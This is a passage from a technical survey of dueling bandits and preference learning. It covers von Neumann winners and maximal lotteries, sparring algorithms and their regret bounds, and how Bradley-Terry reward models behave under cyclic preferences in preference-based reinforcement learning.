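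Brandl's main result also implies that lists this short are unusual for random matrices. If the margins come from independent normal distributions with mean zero, for example, every set with an odd number of arms is equally likely to be the set the winner uses. With 20 arms, the chance that the winner uses at most five is only about 3%. The search rankers probably behave differently because some of them are consistently better than others, which leaves only a few strong contenders. The same seems to be true of elections. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with up to 30 candidates in which the average list had fewer than four, under several models of how voters' preferences arise.

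In the search data, the von Neumann and Copeland winners also overlapped much more than the five-arm examples suggest. In over 99.9% of the matrices, at least one Copeland winner had positive probability in the von Neumann winner, and usually all of them did. The choice between the two concepts may therefore make little difference for data like these.

Whether randomization is acceptable depends on the application. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig expect that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but see less of a problem with frequent small decisions, such as which song an internet radio station plays next. A search engine answers so many queries that each probability is effectively a share of its traffic.

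### Limits of the guarantee

A von Neumann winner beats or ties every arm on average, but the arm it draws in a given round may be a poor choice against a particular opponent. In Brandt's cycle, it draws A 60% of the time, and A loses to C with probability 0.6. When there is no Condorcet winner, every arm loses to or ties with at least one other arm.

The probabilities also don't reflect how many users prefer each option. If there are only two arms and one wins with probability 0.51, the von Neumann winner always plays that arm, and the 49% of users who prefer the other never get it. Brandt compares this with a lottery that picks each option in proportion to its support. When two of three people prefer option a, always choosing a satisfies people with an average probability of 2/3. The proportional lottery lowers that average to 5/9 but gives the third person a chance of getting their choice.

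Brandt also points out that a majority may still want to replace the winning lottery. For Condorcet's three users, the von Neumann winner draws A, B and C equally often. Another lottery draws A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. For the users with rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, this new lottery gives the better result with probability 4/9 and the worse one with probability 2/9, so both would vote for the change. (Otherwise, the two lotteries draw the same response.) For the third user, the new lottery is better with probability 1/9 and worse with probability 5/9. Averaged over all three users, the two lotteries are equally good, and the definition of a von Neumann winner depends only on this average. When there is no Condorcet winner, every lottery has an alternative that a majority would vote for in this way.

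Finally, the probabilities can be sensitive to small changes in preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.51. The von Neumann winner plays each arm a third of the time. If B's chance of beating C rises to 0.53, its margin triples from 0.02 to 0.06, and the von Neumann winner now plays A with probability 3/5 and B and C with probability 1/5 each. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies this problem for comparisons of AI models by users with different primary languages. In its example, a small shift in the mix of users changes the winning lottery even though the majority still prefers the same model in every pair. It proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes.

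A small change in the margins affects the performance of a fixed lottery much less than it affects the winner's probabilities. In the example, a learner that kept playing each arm a third of the time would still beat B in 49.3% of duels. In general, if no margin changes by more than ε, the old winner's average margin against any arm is at least −ε. Dudík and colleagues call such a distribution an *ε-approximate von Neumann winner*. It beats every arm with probability at least 1/2 − ε/2, so a learner with fairly accurate estimates of the margins can find a nearly unbeatable lottery, even if its probabilities are far from those of the exact winner.

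### Earlier discoveries in voting theory

Voting theorists had known the same object for decades as a *maximal lottery*. According to Brandl and colleagues, the French mathematician Germain Kreweras first considered it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed it independently and studied it in more detail in 1984. Fishburn's *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* presents a voting procedure that uses paired comparisons to construct a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", then draws the winner from it. The procedure always selects a candidate who beats all others if there is one, and never selects a candidate when there is another whom everyone prefers.

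Unlike the later version, Kreweras's used only the sign of each margin, so a narrow victory counted as much as a unanimous one. In Brandt's unequal cycle, this gives A, B and C a third each, and a lottery with these probabilities would beat B in only 43% of duels. Fishburn allowed any function of the margins that changes sign when the two candidates trade places. His definition covers both Kreweras's version and the von Neumann winner, which uses the margins themselves.

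Political scientists in 1992, economists in 1993, mathematicians in 1995 and computer scientists in 2010 rediscovered maximal lotteries or close variants, according to Brandl and colleagues. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) counts the von Neumann winner as another independent rediscovery. The references in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* support this, since they include a 2011 paper on voting, cited for the clone criterion, but nothing by Kreweras or Fishburn.

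The work in voting theory also gives a reason to prefer this rule to others. Brandl and colleagues consider two requirements. *Population-consistency* means that if two groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, the combined group should choose it too. *Composition-consistency* is a stronger form of independence of clones. It also covers candidates who are similar but not identical, and specifies how they should divide their joint probability.

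Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because the margins in the combined group are weighted averages of the margins in the two groups. A lottery with no negative average margin in either group therefore has none in the combined group. Borda's rule also satisfies population-consistency, but it fails the requirement about clones. Brandl and colleagues prove that no deterministic voting rule satisfies both requirements. They also prove that maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule that does, under some technical conditions such as continuity.

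### Policies that see a context

The best ranking for a search engine often depends on the query and the user. In the contextual version of the problem, the learner sees some information x, the *context*, before it picks the two arms, and the win probabilities can vary with the context. A policy π is a rule that assigns an arm π(x) to every context x. The learner wants to find the best policy in a given set, such as all decision trees of a certain kind.

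Dudík and colleagues reduce this to the original problem by treating each policy as an arm. To compare two policies π and ρ, draw a random context x, let each policy pick its arm, and hold a duel between the two arms. The margin of π over ρ is the average

M(π, ρ) = E[m(π(x), ρ(x))],

where m is the matrix of margins that applies in the context drawn. M is again skew-symmetric, so the existence proof carries over unchanged. A *contextual von Neumann winner* is a probability distribution over policies that beats or ties every policy in the set.

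Condorcet's three users show how context matters. If the learner can see which user is asking, a policy can assign a different response to each user, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible policies. The policy that gives each user their first choice beats "always A" with probability 5/6, because it ties for the user whose favorite is A and wins for the other two. It also beats the other 25 policies, so it is a Condorcet winner and the learner doesn't need to randomize. The cycle existed only because the learner could not tell the users apart.

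If the set contains only "always A", "always B" and "always C", the preferences are cyclic again, and the contextual von Neumann winner plays each policy with probability 1/3. For the first user, whose ranking is A, B, C, this mixture loses to A in five out of six duels. The guarantee is therefore relative to the available policies and holds on average over contexts, not in each one.

A larger set of policies makes the guarantee stronger but the winner harder to find. Dudík and colleagues consider it even less realistic to expect a Condorcet winner in a large and varied set of policies than among individual rankers. With three arms and only ten contexts, there are already 59,049 possible policies, and the matrix M has about 3.5 billion entries. Dudík and colleagues have far larger policy sets in mind, so a learner cannot estimate M one entry at a time.

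## 2014–2025: learning a von Neumann winner by setting two learners against each other

A learner can approach a von Neumann winner without estimating the whole preference matrix by playing the game against itself. *Sparring*, the third conversion that Ailon and colleagues proposed in 2014, uses this idea. It runs two ordinary bandit algorithms. In each round, one picks the left arm and the other the right, and the two arms duel. The algorithm whose arm wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0.

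Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 of Ailon and colleagues' test settings, and they conjectured that its regret roughly matches that of the two algorithms inside it. This was difficult to prove because, unlike in Doubler and MultiSBM, neither algorithm ever faces a fixed opponent. Ailon and colleagues thought the two might get stuck on poor arms together. They said the difficulty disappears for algorithms designed to cope with an adversary, but left out the details. Dudík and colleagues gave a full proof in 2015, for the contextual problem and without assuming utilities.

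### Regret without a best arm

Write x(t) for the context in round t, a(t) and b(t) for the two arms played, and m for the matrix of margins in that round. Dudík and colleagues define regret as

max over policies π of ½ Σ [m(π(x(t)), a(t)) + m(π(x(t)), b(t))], summed over t = 1, …, T.

This is the margin by which the best fixed policy in hindsight would have won if it had dueled both of the learner's arms in every round. If there is a Condorcet winner and the matrix never changes, this definition agrees with strong regret up to a constant factor.

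Among Condorcet's three users, a learner that always duels A against A has a regret of 1/3 per round, because C has a margin of 1/3 over A. Always dueling B against B or C against C gives the same regret. If the learner draws both arms from the von Neumann winner, every fixed response has an expected margin of zero, and any regret is due to chance. Low regret therefore requires mixing the arms in roughly the right proportions.

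### Why sparring works

The proof requires two *no-regret algorithms*. Over T rounds, the total reward of such an algorithm falls short of the best fixed policy's total by at most some R, whatever the rewards are, and R/T tends to zero as T grows. Dudík and colleagues use Exp4.P, an algorithm from 2011, and call the combination *SparringEXP4.P*.

Exp4.P keeps a weight for every policy. The chance of picking an arm depends on the combined weight of the policies that recommend it. After a duel, the algorithm adjusts the weights of all the policies that recommended the arm it played, so one result provides information about many policies at once. The number of policies, |Π|, therefore enters the bound only through its logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ,

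R ≤ 12 √(K T ln(|Π|/δ)).

Now score each duel as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

1. Let G be the left learner's total score. The right learner's total is −G, because every win for one is a loss for the other.
2. By the left learner's guarantee, no fixed policy would have scored more than G + R against the right arms.
3. By the right learner's guarantee, no fixed policy would have scored more than −G + R against the left arms.
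4. Add the two. G cancels, so no fixed policy would have scored more than 2R against both sides together. Regret is half of this sum, so it is at most R.

Steps 2 and 3 refer to duels that never took place, so Dudík and colleagues imagine that the outcome of every possible duel is fixed before the learners choose. Replacing these outcomes with margins adds another term of the same order as R. The regret of SparringEXP4.P is therefore of order √(KT ln|Π|), even if an adversary picks the contexts and preferences.

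In the earlier example with three arms, ten contexts and 59,049 policies, this formula gives about 5,700 after a million rounds, ignoring the constant. If an algorithm treated each policy as a separate arm, K would be 59,049 and √(KT) alone would be about 243,000.

If contexts and preferences come from a fixed distribution, the same argument yields an approximate von Neumann winner. A regret of R over T rounds means that no policy has an average margin above R/T against the arms the learners played. Picking a past round and one of the two learners at random, then drawing a policy from that learner's distribution in that round, is therefore a strategy that no policy beats by much on average.

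Dudík and colleagues average only the left learner's distributions, which at most doubles the error. The left learner could have broken even by playing a von Neumann winner, so its guarantee implies that G is at least −R. Step 3 then implies that no policy can score more than 2R against the left arms. The error is of order √(K ln|Π|/T), so halving it takes four times as many duels.

### The average settles while the current strategy circles

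The guarantee covers the average over all rounds, and the strategy in any particular round can be much worse. Suppose two learners play rock-paper-scissors and both start with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To remove chance from the example, let each learner see the other's probabilities after every round. Both use a simple form of *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies the probability of each move by

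1 + η × (the move's margin against the opponent's current strategy),

with η = 0.5. Since the learners start from the same strategy and follow the same rule, their strategies stay identical.

In round 1, rock has a margin of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Paper has a margin of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The new probabilities are 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.345 and 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18. They already add up to 1, because a strategy always ties with itself. Repeating the calculation gives the following strategies, each listed as rock, paper, scissors:

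| Round | Current strategy | Average so far | Best reply's chance against current | Best reply's chance against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.475, 0.345, 0.180 | 0.488, 0.322, 0.190 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.436, 0.396, 0.168 | 0.470, 0.347, 0.183 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.187, 0.569, 0.243 | 0.353, 0.457, 0.190 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
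| 15 | 0.166, 0.197, 0.638 | 0.253, 0.424, 0.323 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.483, 0.077, 0.440 | 0.272, 0.344, 0.384 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.737, 0.170, 0.093 | 0.354, 0.298, 0.348 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

(The last two columns count a tie as half a win.)

The learners begin by favoring rock, move to paper because it beats rock, then to scissors, and by round 25 they are back at rock. As they circle, their current strategy also drifts away from the von Neumann winner, which plays each move with probability 1/3. The three margins always add up to zero, so the product of the three factors is below 1 unless all the margins are zero. The product of the three probabilities therefore shrinks in every round, and it is largest when each probability is 1/3. In round 25, an opponent who always plays paper would win 82% of the time against the current strategy, while the best reply to the average of the 25 strategies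 wins only 52% of the time.

With a fixed η, the circle would keep widening and the average would not converge exactly. The regret bound for multiplicative weights has one term proportional to ln K/η and another proportional to ηT, so the best η is of order √(ln K/T), which is smaller for longer runs. An operator who wants a good lottery after T rounds has to keep the average, since the final strategy may be poor.

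### When there are too many policies to list

SparringEXP4.P stores a weight for every policy and updates the weights after each duel. With three arms, going from ten contexts to 30 increases the regret bound only by a factor of √3, but it brings the number of policies to about 206 trillion, too many to update in practice.

Dudík and colleagues therefore give two algorithms that use a *classification oracle*. This routine takes a list of contexts, with a loss for each arm in each context, and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. Standard methods for training classifiers, such as decision trees, roughly solve this problem without checking every policy. The oracle is an idealization because these methods don't always find the best policy.

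Both algorithms begin by collecting data:

1. For m rounds, duel two arms chosen uniformly at random, and record the context, the arms and the result.
2. To estimate the margin of policy π over policy ρ, find the rounds in which π would have chosen the left arm and ρ the right arm. Add up the results, counting +1 for a left win and −1 for a right win, and multiply by K²/m. Each ordered pair of arms comes up in about 1/K² of the rounds, so this estimate is correct on average.
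3. Compute an approximate von Neumann winner for the estimated margins. This step needs no further duels.
4. Draw both arms from this winner for the rest of the T rounds.

The algorithms differ in the third step. *SparringFPL* plays two simulated learners against each other on the recorded data. Each learner repeatedly adds random noise to the costs, then calls the oracle to find the policy that would have done best against all of its opponent's earlier choices. Without the noise, an opponent could predict the next choice and exploit it. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies the left learner chose.

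*ProjectedGD* keeps a single mixture of policies and uses the oracle to find the policy that does best against it. It then shifts the mixture slightly to improve its result against that policy. The shift may lead to a point that no mixture of policies can produce, so the algorithm makes more oracle calls to find a valid mixture nearby.

The price is higher regret. As in the simple strategy for Borda winners, m has to balance the regret from the random duels against the regret from the errors they leave, which here are of order K√(ln|Π|/m) per round. The best choice of m gives a total regret of order

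K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (ln|Π|)^(1/3).

For the example with 59,049 policies and a million rounds, this is about 46,000, eight times the figure for SparringEXP4.P. SparringFPL's bound also allows for more than a billion oracle calls in this example, so storing the weights would take far less computation. The oracle becomes worthwhile only for much larger sets of policies. The random duels don't depend on earlier results, which is a practical advantage because, as Dudík and colleagues point out, many large industrial systems cannot keep changing how they explore as results come in.

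### Lower regret on easier matrices

Without contexts, each arm is a policy, and sparring has regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Ailon and colleagues note that no algorithm can do substantially better if an adversary can change the preferences. But a fixed preference matrix may be much easier than the worst case.

In *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits* (2016), Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues considered matrices whose unique von Neumann winner uses only s of the K arms. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the matrix. With 100 arms and s = 3, a common value of s in Dudík and colleagues' search data, √(sT) is about a sixth of √(KT).

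If s = 1, the matrix has a Condorcet winner, a case in which the algorithms of 2009 to 2015 had already achieved regret of order log T. However, those algorithms need a fixed matrix, so an operator who was unsure whether preferences would change had to choose between low regret on a fixed matrix and protection against changing preferences. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, showed that sparring can provide both if the two learners use Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin. Researchers call algorithms with both properties *best-of-both-worlds*.

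The reason is that Tsallis-INF has a stronger guarantee when it concentrates on one arm. If p(i, t) is its probability of picking arm i in round t, its regret is at most

C Σ √(p(i, t)/t), summed over all rounds and all arms except one,

for a constant C. The excluded arm can be any of them. If the probabilities remain evenly spread, this sum is of order √(KT).

Now suppose there is a Condorcet winner, and write Δ(i) for its lead over arm i, meaning its win probability minus 1/2. Exclude the winner from the sum. For each of the other terms,

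C √(p(i, t)/t) ≤ Δ(i) p(i, t)/2 + C²/(2Δ(i) t),

because the geometric mean of two numbers is never above their arithmetic mean. Picking arm i with probability p(i, t) adds regret in proportion to Δ(i) p(i, t), so the first parts together account for only half of the total regret. Moving that half to the other side leaves the second parts, in which 1/t adds up to about log T. The regret is therefore at most of order

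Σ log T/Δ(i), summed over the inferior arms.

The algorithm requires no advance knowledge of whether the preferences are fixed. Its bound also avoids the extra K² or 1/Δ² terms that Saha and Gaillard found in earlier results for Condorcet winners. But the guarantee doesn't cover sparring between two copies of UCB, because UCB relies on fixed average rewards. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) pursues the same goal for contests among more than two arms, with both Condorcet and Borda winners.

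Saha and Gaillard's bound matches the worst-case lower bound up to a constant, but some matrices allow much less regret. In the three-arm example from the section on Condorcet winners, a learner could rule out C with little regret by dueling it against B, which beats it 90% of the time. The sum above depends only on A's leads, so B and C contribute equally to it.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, extended the analysis to all zero-sum matrix games in which both players use Tsallis-INF. For a dueling bandit whose von Neumann winner uses s arms, one of their bounds has the form

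√(2(s − 1)T) + Σ log T/Δ(i), up to constants,

where the sum covers the unused arms and Δ(i) is now the winner's average margin over arm i. (If there are several winners, s refers to the one that uses the most arms.) The second term is the price of finding out which arms the winner never uses, and the first is the price of mixing the others in the right proportions. With s = 1, the first term disappears.

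This bound resembles the one from Balsubramani and colleagues, but the algorithm is simpler and the winner doesn't have to be unique. Ito and colleagues also show that when there is a Condorcet winner, the current strategies converge to it, so the operator doesn't need to average them. They prove this and a matching lower bound only for games with a unique equilibrium in which each player uses a single action.

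### Facing an opponent that may do anything

In sparring, one program controls both sides. Related work studies a single learner playing a zero-sum game with noisy payoffs against an opponent that can use any strategy. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, compare the learner's total reward with T times the value of the game and call the shortfall *Nash regret*.

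They prove that multiplicative weights and similar algorithms can have a Nash regret of order √T even when each player has only two actions. In one of their examples, the learner's payoffs are 0.75 and 0.25 in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second, and the value of the game is 1/2. If the opponent plays both columns equally often, both rows have an average payoff of 1/2, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. If the opponent instead plays the first column with probability 1/2 + 1/(100√T), the change is too small for the learner to detect reliably from its rewards over T rounds. A learner that keeps playing both rows equally then averages 1/(400√T) less than the value of the game per round, or √T/400 less in total.

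A learner can do better by using the opponent's observed actions. Maiti and colleagues achieved a Nash regret of order log² T for games with two actions per player, and for games of any size if the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole payoff matrix in each round. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, removed both restrictions. In larger games, an opponent can avoid some columns, which leaves the learner with poor estimates of them. Zhang's algorithm stays close to an estimated equilibrium and makes small adjustments after each of the opponent's actions. If the opponent favors some columns for long enough, these adjustments earn more than the value of the game, and the surplus offsets the estimation errors.

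A learner that sees only its own rewards cannot match this, because its regret has a lower bound of order √T. For learners that also see the opponent's actions, Zhang's bound is a factor of log T above the best known lower bound. That lower bound is of order log T and comes from the case where the opponent has only one action, which makes the game an ordinary bandit problem.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, reach log T regret by comparing the learner with the best payoff that a single fixed action can guarantee. With a Condorcet winner, this payoff equals the value of the game, but when preferences form a cycle, it is much easier to match. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move can lose every round, so the target is a payoff of −1 per round.

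These results do not give dueling bandits logarithmic regret. A dueling game is zero-sum with value zero, so the two sides' Nash regrets always add up to zero. Two learners that always play rock both have zero Nash regret, although paper would beat them every time. Under Dudík and colleagues' definition, these learners do have regret, because they are compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. For this kind of regret, Maiti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bound polynomial in log T against every opponent, even with two actions per player.

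Their impossibility result allows the opponent to be hostile, but a dueling bandit algorithm chooses both arms itself, so the result leaves open whether such an algorithm could do better than √T on a fixed matrix without a Condorcet winner. The upper bounds of Balsubramani and colleagues and of Ito and colleagues still grow like √T in that case.

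## 2012–2023: preference learning moves to sequential decisions

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses the two options to be compared. In many tasks, the learner has less control. For example, a person judging a walking robot watches it take many steps, and chance partly determines where each step leads. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* extends dueling bandits to such tasks.

### From arms to trajectories

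The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. An episode lasts H steps, and its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. In each round, the learner picks two policies and runs each for one episode, and a person chooses the better trajectory. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-in-the-loop* that a dueling bandit is the special case with a single state and H = 1, where a trajectory is just one action.

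Longer episodes make the problem much harder. With 6 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, a policy that can act differently at each step involves 60 choices. There are 2^60 such policies, about a billion billion, so the learner can't treat each one as an arm and test it separately. The learner also chooses policies, but people judge trajectories, so a good policy can lose a duel through bad luck. Finally, each judgment covers a whole trajectory, so the learner has to work out which actions were responsible for it, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem.

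### Methods that assume a hidden reward

Most of the early work assumed utility-based preferences. If a trajectory's utility is the sum of hidden rewards at each step, the learner can estimate those rewards from comparisons and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. Riad Akrour and colleagues took this approach in 2012 for small problems, with rewards linear in hand-written features.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written features with neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. One network predicted a reward for each step. The team fitted it to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, using a clip's total predicted reward as its score. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make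 mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. At the same time, a second network learned a policy to maximize the predicted reward.

The team used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and also tested a set of Atari games. Agents learned most of the tasks and games from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, without access to the true reward. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward function.

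Christiano and colleagues chose which clips to show by training several reward networks on different samples of the data and picking the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse. Their paper has no regret bound.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they describe as the first regret guarantee for this setting. Yisong Yue, who had co-introduced dueling bandits ten years earlier, was one of the authors. They started from Self-Sparring, a 2017 dueling bandit algorithm that draws two independent samples from its beliefs about the arms' rewards and duels the best arm of each sample. Their version does the same with policies:

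1. Draw a set of transition probabilities and rewards from the current beliefs, and compute the best policy for them.
2. Repeat the draw independently to get a second policy.
3. Run both policies and ask a person which trajectory is better.
4. Update the beliefs about transitions and rewards.

The last step in estimating the rewards is a linear regression that predicts each answer from the difference in how often the two trajectories used each action in each state. If two trajectories differ in a single action, the answer gives information only about the difference in reward between those two actions. Over many duels, the regression separates the contributions of the individual actions.

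With S states, A actions and a linear link function, the regret over T steps, averaged over the learner's prior on environments, approaches a rate of S√(2AT log A). The result is asymptotic, so it gives no bound for any particular T. In three simulated environments, the algorithm was competitive with one that received the numerical rewards.

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) obtained bounds for finite T. They also no longer assumed that a trajectory's score is a sum over its steps, and instead used a weighted sum of d known features of the whole trajectory, such as whether a robot dropped a cup at any point. The best action can then depend on the past, since a robot that has already dropped the cup has less reason to be careful. The link function is logistic.

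Their algorithm estimates the weights, keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats, and duels the two remaining policies whose difference in score is most uncertain. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, regret grows roughly like d√T. If it has to learn them, regret includes further terms that depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps and also grow like √T.

Later methods use the same kind of uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses people should label. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a neural network on past duels with the Bradley-Terry model. The first arm in each new duel has the highest estimated score. The second has the highest sum of estimated score and a bonus that grows with the uncertainty about how it compares with the first. This favors opponents that are promising and informative. They prove that regret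 grows more slowly than T if the network is wide enough and the scores are not too complex. They also apply their error bound to the reward models of language models, but their experiments use only synthetic data.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit does to a cycle

All these methods rely on a hidden score. Even if the preferences are cyclic, a Bradley-Terry fit returns one score for each option, and we can calculate the resulting ranking.

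Suppose people compare all pairs equally often, and there is enough data for the observed win rates to equal the true win probabilities. The fit chooses the scores r that make the data most likely, so it minimizes

−Σ [p(a beats b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + p(b beats a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))], summed over all pairs.

The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). If we raise r(a) slightly, the term for a and b therefore changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a beats b), which is the predicted win probability minus the true one. At the minimum, these differences must add up to zero for every arm a:

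Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a beats b), summed over all b other than a.

The fitted scores reproduce each arm's total wins, even if they mispredict every pair. Dividing that total by K − 1 gives the arm's Borda score.

Adding 1/2 to both sides for an arm's tie with itself makes the left side Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all K arms. This sum is the same increasing function of r(a) for every arm, so an arm with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

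For example, in Brandt's cycle from the section on the von Neumann winner, A, B and C have total wins of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and their fitted scores are about 0, 0.27 and −0.27.

| Duel | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B beats C | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| C beats A | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The fitted scores reverse two of the three majorities. A policy that maximizes these scores always picks B, although A beats B 60% of the time. The von Neumann winner picks B only a fifth of the time.

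*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the fit can also fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. In the earlier matrix where A beats both other arms with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.9, the fit ranks B first.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this result for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and credited Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal with similar results from 2014. Their theorem concerns *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. They add a small penalty on large scores, because an option that always wins would otherwise get an infinite score. The penalty doesn't change the ranking, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without it. DPO has the same problem, according to *A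 Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

Borda scores also do not reflect how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out, even if the benefit to the minority far outweighs the inconvenience to the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank options by average utility, so no other way of fitting scores can reliably avoid this problem.

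The Borda result depends on equal sampling. If nobody compares B with C in Brandt's cycle, the scores can match the other two pairs exactly, and the ranking becomes C, A, B, the reverse of the one above. The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model is a network that links the scores of similar responses. Borda scores therefore only approximate how a trained reward model ranks responses.

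### Arbitrary preferences over trajectories

Chen and colleagues dropped the hidden reward. In their model, a function takes two trajectories and returns the probability that the first wins, and the preferences don't have to be transitive. The learner only needs to know a family of functions that contains the true one, and a family that contains the true transition probabilities. The regret bound depends on the *eluder dimension* of these families, which is roughly the number of times a learner's estimates can fit all the earlier observations and still be wrong about the next one. For functions that are linear in d features, it is about d.

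Chen and colleagues' algorithm resembles that of Pacchiano and colleagues. It estimates the transitions and preferences from past episodes, keeps the policies that no other policy clearly beats, and duels the pair it is most uncertain about. Its regret grows like √T, where T is now the number of episodes. In the linear case, a lower bound matches this regret's dependence on the number of features and episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient, so the result is mainly about how much data a learner needs.

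To define regret, Chen and colleagues compare the learner with a policy that they assume wins against every other policy with probability at least 1/2. They describe this as an extension of the assumption that a dueling bandit has a best arm. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that such a policy always exists, because it may be randomized. A Condorcet winner is defined similarly but may not exist.

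As in the contextual problem, one can treat every deterministic policy as an arm, so there must be a mixture that beats or ties every policy. A randomized policy that remembers the episode so far can reproduce this mixture. Chen and colleagues' assumption is therefore the definition of a von Neumann winner.

### Turning preferences into rewards

Wang and colleagues concluded that existing algorithms for learning from rewards mostly suffice for learning from preferences, both utility-based and general.

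For utility-based preferences, they place a *Preference-to-Reward interface* between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface first runs a random policy to get a reference trajectory, and starts with a set of candidate reward functions. Whenever the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate how much better the new trajectory is than the reference under each remaining candidate.
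2. If the candidates nearly agree, return that difference without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, have people compare the two trajectories many times, and convert the win rate into a difference in reward. With the logistic link, a win rate of 73% means a difference of about 1.
4. Return this difference, and discard the candidates that fit the answers so far too poorly.

All rewards are relative to the reference trajectory. This shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

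The algorithm needs as many episodes as it would with real rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most of order

d² / (α² g²).

Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward functions, g is the largest error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible differences in reward. The formula reflects that at most about d trajectories can reveal a disagreement among the candidates, and that each takes about d/(α²g²) comparisons. A smaller α requires more comparisons because where the link function is flat, a small error in the win rate becomes a large error in the reward.

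The bound doesn't increase with the number of episodes, so an algorithm that needs more episodes does not by itself create more work for people, but the bound can still be very large. When two trajectories have equal total rewards, the logistic function has a slope of 1/4, and 1/α² is 16. If their total rewards can differ by 10, the slope can fall to about 0.000045, and 1/α² is about 485 million.

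When the states and actions fit in a small table and people compare single steps, Wang and colleagues bound the number of episodes at order H³SA/ε² and the number of comparisons at order H²S²A²/(α²ε²), where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy. With 6 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the bound on comparisons is at least 19 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The interface limits how many trajectories people have to judge, but each trajectory may need a great many judgments.

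### When comparisons cannot identify the best policy

The interface also requires a known link function that is never flat. Wang and colleagues show with two examples that, without these conditions, even knowing every win probability exactly may not be enough to find the policy with the highest reward.

Both examples have three outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Action b always leads to the second outcome, while action a is a gamble between the first and the third.

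In the flat case, people always choose the better outcome, so every win probability is 0 or 1. If the gamble is even and the rewards are 0.5, 0 and −1, action a averages −0.25 and b is the better choice. If the rewards are instead 1, 0 and −0.5, a averages 0.25 and is the better choice. Both sets of rewards fit every comparison, because the comparisons reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Some noise in people's answers is therefore useful, since it shows how close two outcomes are.

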